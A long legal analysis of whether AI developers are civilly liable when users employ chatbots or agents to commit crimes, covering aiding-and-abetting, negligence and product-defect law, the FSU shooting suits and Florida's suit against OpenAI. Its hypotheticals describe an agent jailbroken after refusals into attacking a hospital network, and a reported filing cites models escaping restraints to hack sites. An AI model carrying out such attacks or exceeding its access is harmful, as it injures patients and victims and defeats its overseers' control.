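Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reported that nobody had yet drafted the bill. The legislature can't consider it before its regular session begins in March 2027 unless the governor or legislators call a special session. Ikner's trial has also been postponed, from November 2025 to March 2026, then to October 2026 and now to June 2027, according to Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

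## Civil liability for aiding a wrong

The hospital and its patients can sue the developer even if no one prosecutes it. One possible claim is aiding and abetting, which is easier to prove than the crime of the same name. The standard of proof is lower, and the usual American rule requires the helper to have known about the wrong, but not to have wanted it to succeed. Courts can often order the helper to pay for all of the harm, which matters if the plaintiffs cannot collect from the user.

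### Knowledge and substantial help

Many state courts take the rule from section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. Under that rule, a person is liable for harm done by someone else if he knows that the other's conduct breaches a duty and gives the other substantial assistance or encouragement. Section 876(c) does not require this knowledge, but it applies only if the helper's own conduct, considered separately, breached a duty to the victim, which makes it close to ordinary negligence.

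The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which a federal appeal court in Washington decided in 1983. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who had come home during a break-in. Halberstam's widow sued Welch and Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years. Hamilton had typed letters to the buyers of his stolen goods, kept the records and banked payments in her own name. The courts did not believe her claim that she had known nothing about the burglaries. They held her liable for the killing, although she was not there and had no idea that he would kill anyone, because she knew that he made his money from some kind of property crime at night, and violence is a foreseeable consequence of that.

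The court set out three requirements. The person helped must have committed a wrong that caused injury. The helper must have been generally aware at the time of playing a part in something unlawful, and must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help was substantial, the court considered six factors: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the relationship between the two people, the helper's state of mind and how long the help lasted. Five years of bookkeeping made Hamilton liable, though typing a single letter probably would not have.

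Her case also shows that this liability can extend beyond the wrong the helper knew about. If a helper knows about the hospital break-in and the user's agent then shuts down a ward, the helper may have to pay for foreseeable injuries there as well as for the stolen records.

### Social media and the Istanbul attack

The Supreme Court applied the *Halberstam* test to internet companies in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for ISIS had killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that the companies knew this, and that their software had recommended ISIS videos to people likely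 to watch them.

The Court ruled unanimously against the family, holding that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) notes that courts should still use *Halberstam*'s requirements and factors, and that the help need not be strictly connected to the particular attack. But the more remote the help is from the attack, the more a claimant needs other evidence of culpable participation.

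Knowledge and assistance trade off in a similar way. A helper who does very little must know a good deal about the wrong before a court will infer that he consciously took part. If his help was direct and extraordinary, a court may infer his participation more readily. For example, someone who spends a month building another person a tunnel into a bank vault is more likely to know about the planned theft than someone who drives a stranger across town.

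The claim against the social media companies was weak on both sides of that scale. ISIS had opened accounts like any other user, and the companies' relationship with it was distant and largely indifferent. The recommendation software matched videos to viewers regardless of their content. Nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the companies were not liable merely because ISIS used their services and they did little to prevent it. The Court compared them to telephone companies, which do not become accomplices when customers arrange drug deals by phone.

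The Court left some room for other claims. A supplier might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group something exceptionally dangerous. It might also be liable for failing to act if a separate legal duty required it to. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that different allegations could lead to different conclusions.

### Gun makers and an internet provider

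In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, but not if they knowingly violated gun laws, including by aiding someone else's violation. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted dealers' unlawful sales to traffickers, so the statute barred the suit. SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* records a vote of 9 to 0.

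Mexico said the manufacturers knew that a minority of dealers supplied the traffickers and kept selling without imposing controls. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's answer that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" it fails to police. Mexico had not identified particular unlawful sales that the manufacturers had helped with, and the manufacturers sold mainly through distributors. The Court explained that an ordinary merchant does not become liable just by knowing that some fraction of customers will misuse his goods. He has to do something more to promote the crime. This reasoning strongly favors AI developers, because they have the same kind of knowledge about their customers when they release a model.

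*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, concerned an internet provider's liability for its customers' copyright infringement. Over about two years, a monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying subscribers' connections that had been used to infringe. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. The federal appeal court set aside part of the verdict but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement, reasoning that supplying a product to someone known to be planning to infringe was culpable in itself (IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026)).

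The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to infringement (Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026)). Cox had done neither, and continuing to serve known infringers was not enough to make it liable.

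Every Justice agreed that Cox should win, but only seven joined the majority's reasoning. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued separately that other forms of secondary liability should remain available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

None of these three decisions directly governs the hospital's claim, because they interpret a terrorism statute, a firearms statute and copyright law, while the hospital would rely on state tort law, such as trespass to its computers. *Taamneh* is the most important for a state judge because the Court based its definition on the common law of torts. *Cox* is the least transferable because it requires intent, while section 876(b) requires knowledge.

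### The English rule

English tort law is narrower. A person who helps someone else commit a tort, even knowingly, is jointly liable only if the two had a common design, meaning they acted together to bring about the conduct that turned out to be a tort. The help must also have been more than trivial.

The UK Supreme Court restated the rule in *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish Ltd* (2015). Activists from the Sea Shepherd conservation movement had rammed a fish farm company's cages in the Mediterranean and released the bluefin tuna inside. The company sued the movement's British charity, whose appeal had raised £1,730 for the campaign. The judges broadly agreed on the law, but held by three to two that the charity was not liable because its contribution had been minimal.

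The closest English case to an AI developer's position is probably *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), about a twin-deck cassette recorder that could copy tapes at high speed. Amstrad knew that many buyers would copy music unlawfully, and its advertising drew attention to how easily the machine copied tapes. The House of Lords held that Amstrad was not liable because it had no common design with its customers, who decided for themselves what to record after buying the machines.

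In the United States the civil rule is generally wider than the criminal one, since knowledge can be enough for a tort but the Model Penal Code requires purpose. In England the criminal rule is wider. The weighbridge operator who knowingly let an overloaded lorry leave made his employer an accessory to a crime, but he had no common design with the driver, so someone injured by the lorry would have needed another kind of claim. German civil law makes a helper liable alongside the wrongdoer and uses the criminal law test, so the helper must have acted intentionally, which includes accepting a harm he foresaw.

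### The four variants

The user commits a tort against the hospital in every variant, so the first requirement is met. The table compares the developer in variants A to C with the defendants in the two leading American cases, assuming no employee has looked at the user's account.

| Factor | Linda Hamilton | The platforms in *Taamneh* | The hospital user's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | Burglary, then a killing | Mass murder | Computer break-in and theft of medical records |
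| Amount of help | All the paperwork for selling the goods | The service everyone received | Most of the technical work |
| Presence | Absent | Absent | Its computers ran the attack, but no employee was watching |
| Relationship | Lived with the burglar | Distant | Distant |
| State of mind | Knew of illegal activity | Knew that ISIS used the service | Knew that some customers misuse the service |
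| Duration | Five years | Years | Perhaps one night |

The developer gave far more help than the platforms did, but it knew no more than they did about the wrong that followed.

In variant A the user asks plainly and the agent does the work. The hospital would argue that help this direct makes up for the lack of other evidence of knowledge. Strong evidence of assistance can make up for thin evidence of knowledge, because people who give extraordinary help usually know what it is for. But that inference fails when software gave the help and nobody at the company was aware of it, so it is hard to see how the assistance could make up for having no evidence of knowledge.

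Variant B is worse for the hospital because the agent believed, as far as the word applies, that the hospital had authorised the test. Even if a court took the radical step of treating the agent's understanding as the developer's, the developer would be in the same position as a human consultant who had fallen for the same story. She would not be liable for aiding a breach of duty, because she would not have known of one.

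The refusals in variant C do not change the result by themselves. A court would want to know who had read the log that records them. They also show that the developer had tried to prevent this kind of attack, which makes "culpable participation" an odd description of its role.

In variant D the developer's only help was to publish the weights to everyone at once, perhaps months earlier. The user then removed the safeguards. Amstrad was in much the same position, and so were the gun makers, except that the gun makers were still selling. A publisher would be at greater risk if it had trained a model specifically for breaking into networks and promoted it to people who wanted to do that, because the publisher would then be hard to describe as an ordinary merchant.

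### How a model differs from a platform

The best argument against applying *Taamneh* to AI developers is that a model composes its own material instead of carrying other people's, as a platform does. ISIS made the videos that YouTube recommended. The hospital user supplied a sentence or two, and the agent identified a machine to attack, wrote code for it and rewrote the code when it failed. No other customer received that code. The Court excused the platforms partly because their software treated all content alike, but a developer trains its model to distinguish between requests and refuse some of them, and that training shapes what the user receives when the model complies.

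The difference already matters for a separate defence, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over material that somebody else provides. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the companion case to *Taamneh*, the Court declined to decide how far section 230 covers recommendations. At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection would not extend to an AI system that composes poetry or polemics, because this goes beyond selecting what others have written. By that reasoning, it surely would not extend to a system that writes code to attack a particular hospital.

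The developer's reply is that none of its employees knew about this help or chose to give it. They built a process that turns requests into answers and offered it to everybody on the same terms. The company did nothing specific for this user, even though the process produced an answer specific to him. Participation can be "conscious" only if it is a person's, and the law does not treat the model as a person.

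The reply is right about aiding and abetting, at least while nobody at the developer has looked at the user's account. Tailored help shows that the assistance was substantial, which was seriously in doubt in *Taamneh*, but it does not show that the developer knew about the wrong. It still leaves a developer much closer to liability than a platform, because fairly little knowledge about the customer could be enough to make a company liable if it has provided most of the attack.

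### An account flagged and left open

Suppose in variant C the developer's monitoring software flags the account after the fourth refusal. If nobody has read the alert yet, the company still has no relevant knowledge, unless its managers deliberately avoided looking at such alerts.

The developer is more likely to be liable once an employee reads the alert. Suppose she sees a real hospital's network address and several attempts to get round a refusal. She suspects an attack but can't rule out a security test. On *Taamneh*'s sliding scale, the amount of help now counts heavily against the developer, and a jury might find that she knew enough. If she then confirms that the hospital authorised nothing and leaves the account running, section 876(b) appears to be satisfied, because she knows of the breach and her employer's computers are providing the help. The company would be vicariously liable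 for her wrong, so the hospital would not have to show that a director was at fault.

The developer would rely on *Cox*. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) describes the music companies' argument that Cox knowingly kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while disconnecting people who didn't pay. Cox won, and leaving a flagged account open resembles what it was accused of.

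A state court would have good reasons not to follow *Cox* here. The decision sets a rule for copyright, and Sterne Kessler (2026), a law firm, ties it to the Court's earlier copyright cases. Disconnecting a household from the internet cuts everyone in it off from work, school and the bank, while suspending one coding agent for a few hours does little damage. Cox also only carried data, whereas the agent keeps designing the attack after the employee has read the alert, so the developer is supplying new help with knowledge of its purpose.

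Liability under *Halberstam* depends on what the helper knew while helping. If the employee first reads the alert the next morning, the company did not knowingly assist the break-in. But if the user is still there when she reads it, asking the agent to sort the records by diagnosis so that he can sell them, any help from then on is help with a wrong the employee knows about.

The hospital might create that knowledge itself. If its security staff notice the intrusion and trace it to the developer's servers, they can write to the company during the attack. One message that names the victim and the time would help the hospital's claim more than thousands of general warnings. It would also give the hospital a specific fact to put in its complaint. The Supreme Court rejected the claims in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* on the complaints alone, before the claimants could demand internal records,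 so a hospital that doesn't know who read which alert may never get the chance to find out.

In England, even an employee who knows exactly what the user is doing and doesn't intervene probably has no common design with him. She might be an accessory to his crime without making the company jointly liable for his tort.

### Florida's civil suit against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly dangerous design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and is separate from the state's criminal investigation. News coverage, including WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, reported that the state accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters.

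The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, none of them for aiding and abetting. Four are under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The phrase appears only in the factual allegations, in three places. In two of them, the state describes ChatGPT, not OpenAI, as aiding and abetting. In the third, the state says that shooters "have been aided and abetted" because of the company's misrepresentations and its "careless introduction" of the product, but carelessness does not satisfy section 876(b).

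Florida makes the argument from tailored help, alleging that anyone with a free account can get "bespoke advice on weapons and tactics". It describes the conversations before the Florida State University shooting. It also describes advice to the man accused of killing two University of South Florida students about how to dispose of bodies, how to alter a car's identification number and whether police check cars at a crime scene. Much of that advice concerns hiding a killing rather than carrying one out.

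Florida alleges far more general knowledge. It quotes a 2015 interview in which Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes", and concludes that OpenAI has known for years what its product does. Florida alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for a later model, GPT-4o, to one week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The Florida State gunman is not among the five people Florida names as users of that model.

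If all of this is true, OpenAI knew that some users would get help with crimes, but that doesn't mean anyone there knew about these users. The complaint mentions the killings in British Columbia but omits the reports that OpenAI staff had discussed the alleged killer's account months earlier, which would be the most specific evidence of knowledge available. On the facts pleaded, a claim for aiding and abetting would probably have failed for the same reason as Mexico's.

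Florida doesn't have to prove that kind of knowledge for the claims it did bring. Under its trade practices statute, a violation is "willful" if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and the penalty is up to $10,000 for each violation. The state also seeks damages and permanent injunctions.

So far the case has mostly concerned which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it from a state court in Highlands County to the federal court in Fort Pierce, before Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). In September a federal judge sent it back. Some of Florida's consumer claims rest on alleged breaches of a federal children's privacy law, but the judge held that this did not give the federal court jurisdiction (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*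 (2026)).

On September 28, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). OpenAI responded that it was committed to working with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". No ruling appears in press reports from the end of September.

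Much of the new evidence in the motion concerns a different danger. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) lists incidents in which OpenAI's models got past their restraints while carrying out tasks, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. Such incidents may persuade a judge that OpenAI can't control its models, but they would not help a claim for aiding and abetting unless a person had committed a wrong for the company to aid.

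## The developer's own negligence and defective products

The hospital can also sue the developer for carelessness in building, releasing or running the agent, or on the ground that the agent was a defective product. Neither claim requires proof that the developer took part in the user's wrong or that an employee knew about the user. If nobody at the company was monitoring the agent, a claim for aiding and abetting usually fails, but the hospital may argue that the failure to monitor was careless.

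### The duty of care

Under American law, someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people it endangers, while a bystander who could have prevented another person's crime usually owes the victim nothing. The developer will describe itself as a bystander, which is hard to accept in variants A to C because its own computers carried out the attack.

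Florida's rule on duty of care is broad. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever an activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be able to control the risk.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, applied this rule to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. The company argued that it had no special relationship with him requiring it to prevent his suicide. Conway found no authority for the special relationship Garcia alleged, but held that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was able to control that risk. The company had asked her to dismiss the case before trial,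 so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Florida's law on therapists gives the second argument some support. In 1991 a Florida appeal court refused to adopt the rule from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Florida's legislature has since required psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police, but a company with an enormous number of users seems less likely to owe such a duty than a psychiatrist treating one patient.

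But the victims also complain about ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI's own system produced. Even if a business has no duty to warn the public about a dangerous customer, it may have a duty not to help him carelessly.

English law starts from a narrower position. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged the buildings next door. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable. Lord Goff said there is generally no duty to prevent other people from causing deliberate damage, but he recognised exceptions, including one for a defendant who creates a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off. The hospital would argue that an agent able to attack networks is such a source of danger, and the developer would answer that it sells a coding tool.

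Courts in both countries are more willing to award compensation for negligently caused injury or property damage than for purely financial loss. If the agent shuts down a ward's computers and a patient misses a dose of insulin, she has an ordinary injury claim. The hospital's bill for security consultants is mostly financial loss, and many courts would refuse to make a careless developer pay it.

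### What counts as careless

Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose that suspending accounts after several refused requests to attack a network would cost the developer $3 million a year in staff and lost customers. If suspensions would prevent one $10 million break-in every two years, the expected saving is $5 million a year, and the developer is careless not to use them. If most banned users opened new accounts, so that suspensions prevented only one break-in every five years, the expected saving would be $2 million a year, and the developer could reasonably leave them out. These numbers are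 invented, and juries rarely get real ones. The burden of suspending accounts also includes the work that legitimate security testers lose when the agent turns them away.

Reasonable care may require precautions against someone else's crime. Under section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, conduct can lack reasonable care because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, another person's misconduct. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man who had been drinking heavily bought a rifle at a Florida shop, where the clerk completed the paperwork for him. He then shot his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, and left her paralysed. Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable for selling a gun to a buyer it knows, or should know, is drunk.

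Proving that the developer should have known is much easier than proving the knowledge required for aiding and abetting. In variant C, the developer's software refused the user several times before it complied. Even without finding that anybody saw those refusals, a jury could decide that a reasonable company would have arranged for a person or other software to act on them.

The developer is probably easiest to call careless in variant A, because any tester would first try a user who openly asks for help with a crime. In variant B, the hospital would have to show that the developer should have checked the user's story. It could point out that companies often verify who controls a website by asking the person to place a code on it, and that an agent could require the same proof before attacking a live network. This would inconvenience honest testers a little, but it would have stopped the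 user, who had no access to the hospital's systems when he lied.

### When the user's crime doesn't excuse the developer

The developer will argue that the user's crime was an intervening act that broke the causal link. Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who negligently gives a criminal an opportunity is not liable for the crime unless he realised or should have realised that such an opportunity might arise and that somebody might take it.

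Section 449 goes further by providing that another person's act, even a crime, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make him negligent. The English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948) shows why. A decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and took the owner's jewellery. The only reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out, so the decorator's duty to lock it would have been worthless if the theft had excused him.

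American courts have applied the same reasoning to violence. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train in Virginia carried a young woman past her station, and the conductor told her to walk back. Her route passed a place known for dangerous vagrants, and two men raped her. The court held that their crimes did not release the railroad from liability, because the danger of an attack was what made it careless to leave her there.

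Section 34 of the later Restatement makes this test more general. When an independent act also contributes to the harm, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. The hospital's claim easily meets this test in variants A to C, because the safeguards are meant to stop users from breaking into networks. The developer would not be liable for the injury if the user sold the records, bought a motorcycle with the money and ran somebody over.

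In negligence, a developer's knowledge that some users will do harm can be enough, though it was not in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, because a safeguard protects against every user at once. It is almost certain that some customer will attack a hospital, even though any particular customer is very unlikely to. OpenAI's published warning that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes is good evidence that the company could foresee the problem, though it proves very little about one gunman. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, made the point when she said "OpenAI knew this would happen" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

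### Whether the help made a difference

The claimant must also show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. The hospital could show this if the user had no technical skill. The developer would reply that the user would have turned to a competitor's agent, or downloaded a model, and broken in a day later. The strength of that reply depends on what the alternatives could do and how determined the user was.

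Causation is harder to prove in the Florida State University suits than it appears from the published chat logs. In the exchange that attracted the most attention, ChatGPT explained a shotgun's safety catch just before the shooting. But according to Joshi's complaint, the shotgun did not fire, and the gunman went back to his car for a Glock handgun and shot his victims with that. ChatGPT's explanation may therefore not have caused any of the injuries.

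Other answers are more closely connected to the deaths. ChatGPT allegedly told him that the Glock had no safety, that he should keep his finger off the trigger until he was ready to shoot, and that the student union was busiest between 11:30 and 1:30. He attacked at 11:57. OpenAI can reply that a student at the university could have worked out when people had lunch, and that a gun's manual explains how to fire it. Elizabeth Mall, who was injured in the attack, alleges that he could not have carried it out without ChatGPT (Mall (2026), in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*). She probably can't prove that, and a narrower claim would serve her better.

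The more promising argument is that OpenAI failed to act over several months. Mall quotes the company's own account of how a small team reviews conversations that suggest a user is planning to hurt others and may refer imminent threats to the police. If that team had seen the messages about guns, earlier massacres and media coverage, it might have banned the account or called the police. She would have to show that this would have happened in time to prevent the shooting. OpenAI also published this account after the shooting, when it admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a jury would have to decide what the company knew and could have done by April 2025.

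*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law school article, predicts that the negligence claims in such suits will depend on causation and the facts of each case. That seems right, and it gives the hospital a stronger claim than the shooting victims, because an agent that writes and runs the attack has usually made an obvious difference, while a chatbot that answers questions may have added little to a plan already under way.

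### Whether a model is a product

American law can make the manufacturer of a defective product that injures somebody liable without proof of carelessness, a rule called strict liability. Bystanders can sue on this basis as well as buyers, so neither Chabba's family nor a hospital patient would need to have been a customer.

A defective product claim is difficult because an AI system may not count as a "product". The examples of products in the *Restatement (Second)* include a car, a water heater and a chair, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), families of students killed in a school shooting in Kentucky sued companies whose video games, film and websites had allegedly influenced the killer. A federal appeal court held that the ideas in them were not products. Courts have also typically regarded software as a service,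 according to the law school article.

Conway took a middle position in *Garcia*, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are content. She also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, had no way to report problems, couldn't exclude indecent material and gave its characters human mannerisms, and Conway treated these as matters of design.

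Eric Goldman, a law professor, calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that the app's design is a form of expression. He thinks products liability should apply only to physical goods.

He is right that the line is hard to draw for a chatbot, since a complaint that ChatGPT should have refused a question about a student union is partly a complaint about its answer. The line is much easier to draw for the hospital user's agent, which sent commands to a network and changed what happened there. Its attack code conveyed no ideas to the hospital. A court could treat such an agent as a product even if it rejected every claim about a chatbot's advice.

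*Garcia* also affects companies that supply models to other businesses. Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because it had allegedly supplied technology and helped to integrate it into the app. A component's maker is liable only if the component is itself defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product that was defective as a result. A developer that merely sells access to a sound model could rely on those limits. The rule is therefore narrower than Goldman fears, who worries that any company offering its model to other businesses could become strictly liable for what they build.

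No appeal court has reviewed the decision. The court refused in July 2025 to let the companies appeal early, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement in principle covered several families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's view at an early stage, though many later claimants cite it.

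Another case has moved forward without a ruling on the question. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates have brought separate suits against OpenAI, one in federal court and one in a California state court, with similar claims of defective design. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal suit or pause it to wait for the state one, and accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", as Courthouse News reports. He decided only whether both cases could proceed.

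### Defective design and foreseeable misuse

If a model is a product, plaintiffs who challenge its safeguards will usually allege a design defect, because every copy has the same weakness. A missing brake pad on a single car would instead be a manufacturing defect.

Courts use two main tests for defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, which Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2015, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, which makes strict liability look much like negligence.

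Joshi pleads both tests. She argues that an ordinary consumer would not expect a chatbot to help plan a school shooting. She also lists alternative designs, including better filters, jailbreak detection, software that recognises dangerous intent, and automatic referral to human reviewers. These are sensible, but she will need to show how they would have changed what happened. Jailbreak detection would have made no difference, because no report suggests that the gunman used a jailbreak, but software that linked his questions across conversations might have helped.

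Mall frames her design claim more carefully. She describes the chatbot's tendency to flatter users, personality, memory of earlier conversations and procedure for referring threats to reviewers as features that OpenAI's engineers can adjust. This helps her claim qualify as a product claim under the distinction drawn in *Garcia*. She also names Sam Altman as a defendant and alleges that he undermined safety reviews.

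A manufacturer can't defend a design just by showing that somebody misused the product. Carmakers must design for crashes because crashes are foreseeable, even though they aren't intended. Courts have been less willing to hold manufacturers liable when the misuse is a deliberate crime. A kitchen knife used in a stabbing is not defective, because it is meant to cut well. The developer's own statements make its agent harder to compare to a knife. A developer that trains its agent to refuse attacks on hospitals, and tells the public so, would struggle to argue that an agent that carries one out is working properly.

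### A jailbreak of a hosted model

In variant C, the developer might argue that the user altered the product. American law generally holds a manufacturer responsible for the product as it left the factory, and claimants normally have to plead, as Joshi does, that it reached the user without substantial change.

Jailbreaking a hosted model does not alter it. The user types a prompt into the same box as everyone else, the weights stay the same, and the next customer gets the same agent.

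Jailbreaking is a foreseeable misuse, since developers already train their models to resist it. It is harder to say whether a successful jailbreak proves that the design was defective.

A user's success in getting round an AI system's safeguards shouldn't by itself prove that the system was defective. The most useful comparison is *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988). Somebody put cyanide in a package of Tylenol, a painkiller, and a woman in New York died after taking it. The packaging had three features meant to reveal tampering, and the poisoner got round all of them. The court dismissed the claim that the packaging was defective because no packaging could stop every determined poisoner and the claimant had not shown that a better design was reasonably available.

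The jailbreak is still evidence, and its weight depends on how hard the user had to work. If he copied a prompt that had been on a public forum for six months, the obvious alternative design is the same agent with that prompt blocked. If he spent three weeks devising a new attack, the developer is in much the same position as the maker of Tylenol when someone poisoned its capsules in 1982. A court might also consider the rest of the system. Locking the user's account after a fourth refused attempt to attack a hospital, for example, could have stopped him even if the developer knew nothing about the prompt that eventually worked.

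### A downloaded model with its safeguards removed

Variant D really is an alteration, because the user changed the weights themselves. The closest cases involve industrial machines whose owners removed the guards.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the owner of a plastic-moulding machine had cut a hole in its safety gate, and a young worker reached through it and injured his hand. The manufacturer knew that customers cut such holes, but New York's highest court held that it was not liable because it did not have to design a machine whose safety features nobody could get round. The developer of a downloadable model would rely on that holding if a user had removed the model's safeguards.

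The same court made an exception in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which concerned a forklift truck with a removable overhead guard. It let the injured worker's claim go to trial because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the truck to be usable without the guard. The hospital would argue that publishing weights is similar. The developer gave the public a model that anyone could retrain, and knew that retraining can remove the refusals. Courts in some other states don't follow New York and instead ask whether the alteration was foreseeable. The hospital would have a much stronger case there, because it was plainly foreseeable that someone would retrain the model to remove its refusals.

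The hospital would still need to identify an alternative design. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers may not qualify, because courts are reluctant to call a product defective for being the kind of product it is, and a court could treat a hosted model as a different product from a downloadable one. The hospital would have a stronger case if it showed that the developer could have left the most dangerous skills out of the model, or made its safeguards harder to remove, and still published something useful.

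Negligence avoids part of this problem because the hospital can challenge the decision to release the model rather than its design. Florida's requirement that the defendant be able to control the risk doesn't rule this out, since the developer had complete control until release. But the hospital would have to prove that releasing the model was careless at the time. The user may also have needed months of work and extra training data to make the model good at hacking, and a jury could reasonably attribute more of the harm to him than to the developer.

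### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

The Florida State University suits will test many of these arguments. Joshi sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. Mall sued in July, as did another victim, Madison Askins, in a separate complaint with the same title. Neither named Ikner as a defendant. Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed another suit in August.

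In October 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss three of the suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises two of its arguments: that a chatbot's maker is not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one.

The core of the argument about factual information is strong. Few people would want an encyclopedia's publisher held liable when a poisoner looks up arsenic. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an allegedly inaccurate guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. If courts protect a publisher of false information, a company that supplies accurate information can reasonably ask for the same protection.

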